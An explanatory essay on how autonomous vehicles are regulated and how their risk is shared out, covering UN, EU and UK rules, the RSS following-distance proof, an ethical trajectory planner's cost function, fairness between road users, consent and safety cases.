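On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The British consultation quotes the draft's general standard, which is safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", and gives early 2027 as the expected start date for the rules. Sidley, a law firm, notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a draft companion UN regulation relies on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single performance figure.

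In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site that follows EU law, describes the EU's scheme for small series, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. If 1,500 cars each drove for 3,000 hours a year and were as dangerous as cars driven by humans, they would have four or five fatal accidents a year. The cap therefore limits the total harm from a new type without anyone having to agree on an acceptable accident rate. A draft amendment published in January 2026 cites developments since 2022 that bear on large-scale deployment, when such a cap would no longer help.

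Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026, most of them about conduct, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

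The Department considered but rejected a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a figure, accident rates differ between kinds of road, and collision statistics are available only after a car is in use. These are good practical reasons, and the earlier calculation about clean records supports the first. The same government has nevertheless set a target of 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 2035. A target for all roads together is easier to set because enough accidents already happen on them to measure.

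Without a numerical standard, the Department relies on its expectation that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. But it acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. For example, a car could pass every conduct test designed for people and still have a software fault. The conduct standard is useful for deciding whether to let a car onto the road, but only accident figures can show whether the fleet is as safe as expected.

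The meaning of "careful and competent" is also unclear. The Dutch vehicle authority has been considering a precise version for automated lane-keeping, in which the car must drive as well as somebody who qualifies for training as a driving examiner. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. According to the Department, participants in its research workshops accepted the standard more readily when they understood that it was higher than average.

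### A following distance with a proof

A careful driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but a program needs that distance defined in metres. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the company Mobileye turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that nobody has given you, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

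RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, as long as other drivers stay within certain bounds. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the surrounding cars from driving into it.

Suppose one car follows another at speed v_r, and the car in front is travelling at v_f. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

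or zero if this comes out negative. Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it must brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the car in front may brake. The first three terms give the distance the car behind covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², then

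d = 10 + 0.375 + 57.78 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

Once the gap falls below d, the car behind must make the "proper response": it may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. A collision could happen only while the gap was unsafe. But each unsafe period begins when the gap is only just too small, and the formula allows enough room for the proper response from that point, so no unsafe period ends in a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of this proof for movement along a lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also presents a way to turn the verified model into code that keeps its safety guarantees.

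The proof depends on B, the braking rate of the car in front, which the car behind cannot know. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is about 48 metres, and the proof no longer covers a car following 43 metres behind. In the worst case, that car will hit the one in front at about 6 m/s. If it keeps a steady speed during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it will stop about three metres short of the car in front.

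If we assume a larger B, the guarantee is more reliable but the road carries fewer cars. The table shows how many cars a lane can carry at 20 m/s, estimated by adding a car length of five metres to each gap.

| Hardest braking assumed | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | about 1,350 |
| No limit | 68 m | about 980 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and note that the boundary between them depends on what a society accepts. Measuring how hard cars brake doesn't determine how many exceptions to allow to keep traffic moving.

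RSS also sets a risk target of one death per billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, and they based the figure on airbags and aviation standards rather than asking the public. They argue that a car with separate sensor systems could meet the target after about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, but this again depends on the sensors failing independently.

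Even a car that followed RSS perfectly could fail to reduce overall harm. If its sudden braking led human drivers to run into it, accidents might increase without the car ever being at fault. A regulator would therefore approve the car if it considered only fault, but not if it counted injuries.

### A planner that shares out risk

RSS specifies what a car owes to others if they stay within bounds, but not how to divide the risk that remains. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, made that division part of the car's planning. At each time step, their program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. The risk at any moment is

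R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The program uses the highest value along the path.

A neural network supplies p by predicting where other people will go. The researchers used American crash records to estimate H, the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. H depends on speed, mass, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Mass matters a great deal. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the formula gives a change in speed of 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and less than 0.5 m/s for the car. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

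The program rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then chooses the path with the lowest cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no acceptable path exists, it considers only the risk cost, which is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight, and the terms represent four principles:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so that risks are more equal when it is low.
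- J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- J_R reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

For example, suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, nobody is to blame, and the worst possible harm is the same on every path. Then only the average and difference terms matter, and we give them equal weights.

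| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.009 | 0.0145 |
| Swing out early | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Swing out late | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |

A planner that only minimised average risk would pass close to the cyclist. The equality term makes the car swing out early, which slightly increases the total risk but protects the cyclist. This seems right to many people, since the cyclist gains nothing from the car's journey.

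But with the same weights, the formula ranks swinging out late above passing close, although this makes the passenger's risk ten times higher and the cyclist no safer. Philosophers call this "levelling down". It happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on the average, however many people are on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, which meets this condition. A better path will usually be available, as it is here, but a planner should not count a change as an improvement if it raises someone's risk and lowers nobody's.

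The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intend it to reduce a responsible person's weight without ever making the car seek to endanger them. In the printed formulas, however, J_B divides the risks by the number of road users and J_R does not. If there are three road users and one is half responsible, that person's risk has a combined weight of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 in the two terms. Unless the other principles outweigh this, the cost function's value falls as the risk to that person rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would correct this.

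### What the simulations measured

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one that protected only its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Each drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

In a comparison of the 100 highest risks that each planner imposed on each group, the ethical planner posed much less risk than the selfish one to other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, and slightly more to the car itself. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than anyone else, because a collision hurts them more.

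In the simulated accidents, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the main result is about risks that the planner's own model calculated, and the accidents only partly confirm it.

A successor, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), proposes a planner that minimises risk from one road user's perspective and can switch to any other's. The paper treats driving ethics as hard to define objectively, and so hard to measure or control. Switching perspectives would at least let engineers compare how each choice of perspective affects the other road users, though someone still has to choose which one the car uses.

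### Fewer deaths, different victims

A city could reduce its total road deaths and still make some people less safe. Suppose human drivers there kill 40 car occupants and 60 pedestrians a year. The city is considering three driverless fleets, each of which would kill 70 people a year. For simplicity, the two groups are equal in size and do not overlap.

| Fleet | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed |
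|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 60 |
| Passengers first | 5 | 65 |
| Equal improvement | 25 | 45 |
| Equal outcome | 35 | 35 |

The last two follow approaches that Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, call "fairness in improvement" and "fairness in outcome". Fairness in improvement means reducing each risk by a similar amount, while fairness in outcome means concentrating on the highest risks until all are similar. Pedestrians do best under fairness in outcome, but the occupants could object that they gain much less than they would under fairness in improvement.

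If the cost of further improvement is the same for each fleet, ALARP gives no reason to prefer one over another. Menon and Alexander stress that several designs can meet that standard while distributing the risk differently. All three fleets are also acceptable when compared with human drivers. If engineers reduced occupant deaths in the passengers-first fleet from 5 to 3, a city that looked only at total deaths would choose that fleet, even though it kills more pedestrians than human drivers do.

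The British draft limits such transfers. Its sixth principle requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The Department explains this more strictly, saying that overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. Five more pedestrian deaths would clearly violate the Department's explanation, but whether they violate the principle itself depends on what "disproportionate" means when the same change saves 35 occupants.

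### Chances beforehand and fates afterwards

Philosophers distinguish between judging a policy *ex ante*, by the chances it gives each person beforehand, and judging it *ex post*, by what happens to people in the end. The two approaches can lead to different judgements of the same fleet.

Menon and Alexander imagine a car that causes fewer collisions but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it must hit somebody. Suppose that human drivers hit 50 small pedestrians and 50 tall ones a year, and these cars hit 40, all of them small. Everybody is safer than before, but small people now bear all the risk. A car that chose between pedestrians at random would hit about 20 of each. Always hitting the smaller person is wrong because of the chances people face beforehand, since small people could have had half the risk without any increase in total injuries. Counting injuries afterwards does not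 explain the wrong, because 40 people get hurt in both cases. The sixth British principle would not obviously prohibit this car, since neither group faces more risk than it did with human drivers.

Judging by chances also makes it easier to justify the equal-improvement fleet. Everyone in the city is less likely to die than before, so everyone has reason to accept the change. Yet some of the 70 people the fleet kills would have survived under human drivers, because the machines make different mistakes. The victims' families could fairly say that the new cars killed their relatives. The best reply is that nobody could have known who the victims would be, and that each of them had a better chance of surviving with the new cars.

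That reply fails if the manufacturer could have known more. Suppose its sensors often miss people in wheelchairs. The average pedestrian's risk has fallen, but a wheelchair user's has risen, and the manufacturer could have found this out by testing. Anyone who judges risks by people's chances must therefore decide how finely to divide people into groups. As predictions improve, each person's estimated chance of being hit moves closer to zero or one. If a manufacturer knew exactly whom its cars would hit, it could no longer defend itself by saying that everybody had a good chance.

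Both judgements are worth making. A regulator can check before approval that no identifiable group faces a higher risk, and check afterwards who was hurt. If the injuries fall mostly on one group, the earlier risk estimates may have been wrong.

### Who agreed to this?

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be near a driverless car. Menon and Alexander therefore think informed consent requires manufacturers to tell the public about any trade-offs they make for ethical reasons, such as putting passengers before pedestrians.

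Information is not enough for consent, though. A pedestrian who learns that the local taxis protect passengers first still has to cross the road to get to work. Refusing the risk would mean staying at home, which is an unfair thing to require when the risk benefits someone else. A vote or public consultation can authorise a rule for everyone, but the people who lose by it may be a minority. Menon and Alexander draw a comparison with compulsory vaccination, which saves lives overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

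They also argue that consent requires an accurate view of the risk, which not everyone has. Drawing on earlier research into how people see risks from machines, they suggest that the people most likely to think the cars safe are also likely to bear more of the danger, because they have less economic power. If so, the people who accept the cars in a survey showing widespread acceptance could include some who would object if they knew their own risk.

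A driver who takes a bend too fast may get hurt. The developer of an autonomous car makes the equivalent choice months in advance and faces no physical risk. Menon and Alexander conclude that the public may expect better decisions from developers, who have time to think. But developers also have to sell cars, and surveys show that buyers prefer cars that put their own passengers first.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus, but they also consider individual choice important and suggest that users might choose some of the planner's ethical settings. A passenger can reasonably choose how much risk to take for a faster journey, but the same setting determines how close the car passes to a cyclist, who cannot change it. Users could be allowed to make their car more cautious towards others, but not less cautious than a fixed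 minimum.

### What a safety case can hold

The UN rules require the manufacturer to write the safety case. The case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. Menon and Alexander think this structure is necessary because a formal proof cannot show that its own specification is right, and verifying a whole car has traditionally been impractical.

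A safety case for following other traffic could use the 43-metre gap:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The car never hits the vehicle ahead if its sensors are correct and that vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Machine-checked proof |
| Vehicles ahead brake harder than this in at most 1 in 1,000 emergency stops | Measurements on the road |
| The remaining risk does not fall mainly on one group | Crash simulations for each kind of road user |
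| The remaining risk is worth accepting | Costs and benefits of a longer gap, and public consultation |

Because of the proof, the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how often the car hits others in ordinary braking, but it still has to estimate how often the proof applies. If the car meets one emergency stop per 10,000 hours, the guarantee lapses once per 10 million hours. Not every lapse leads to a collision, and few of those collisions would be fatal. If at most one lapse in 100 killed someone, this hazard would cause no more than one death per billion hours. At that rate, it would use up all of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target and leave nothing for sensor errors.

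Menon and Alexander extend the method to ethics. Developers state their ethical position, justify it by the norms of the place where the car will drive, and translate it into a "risk profile" that engineers can design for. Their ten profiles include ones for reducing the most likely accidents, the most severe accidents, or accidents that endanger a particular group. For example, a developer who wanted to protect children might choose a sensor that is better at distinguishing them from adults. The developer would then provide evidence that the finished car fits the profile, and later watch for behaviour that conflicts with it.

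The template accepts selfish motives, such as protecting a company's reputation, so that others can see and question them. This is sensible in principle, but a company that put passengers first to increase sales would have a strong incentive to give another reason for the decision. Menon and Alexander had not yet tried the method on a working example.

### Where a value judgement can hide

Some value judgements in a safety case look like technical details. In *Beyond the Triplet* (2026), a conference paper on the politics of risk analysis, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni argue that analysts make such judgements when they decide what counts as a hazard or a consequence, before calculating anything. Their argument is conceptual and mostly about other technologies, but driverless cars illustrate it well.

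Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, and measure harm by the probability of any injury that is at least serious. This measure is still a judgement about death and injury, because the planner treats a path that could kill someone and a path that could badly break their leg as equally harmful if a serious or worse injury is equally likely on both.

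The choice of groups can also hide a judgement. Readers of the safety case can check the figures for each group it includes, but not for a group that nobody counted separately, such as wheelchair users.

Even the 8 m/s² in the proof reflects a decision about how many rear-end collisions to accept in return for more traffic, although it could be mistaken for a fact about brakes. That decision affects some people more than others, since a motorcyclist hit from behind has no bodywork for protection. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to repeat the calculation with 10 m/s². The gap would grow by five metres and the lane would carry about 140 fewer cars an hour. Anyone who preferred the shorter gap would then have to explain why carrying those cars justifies the extra risk to the motorcyclist.
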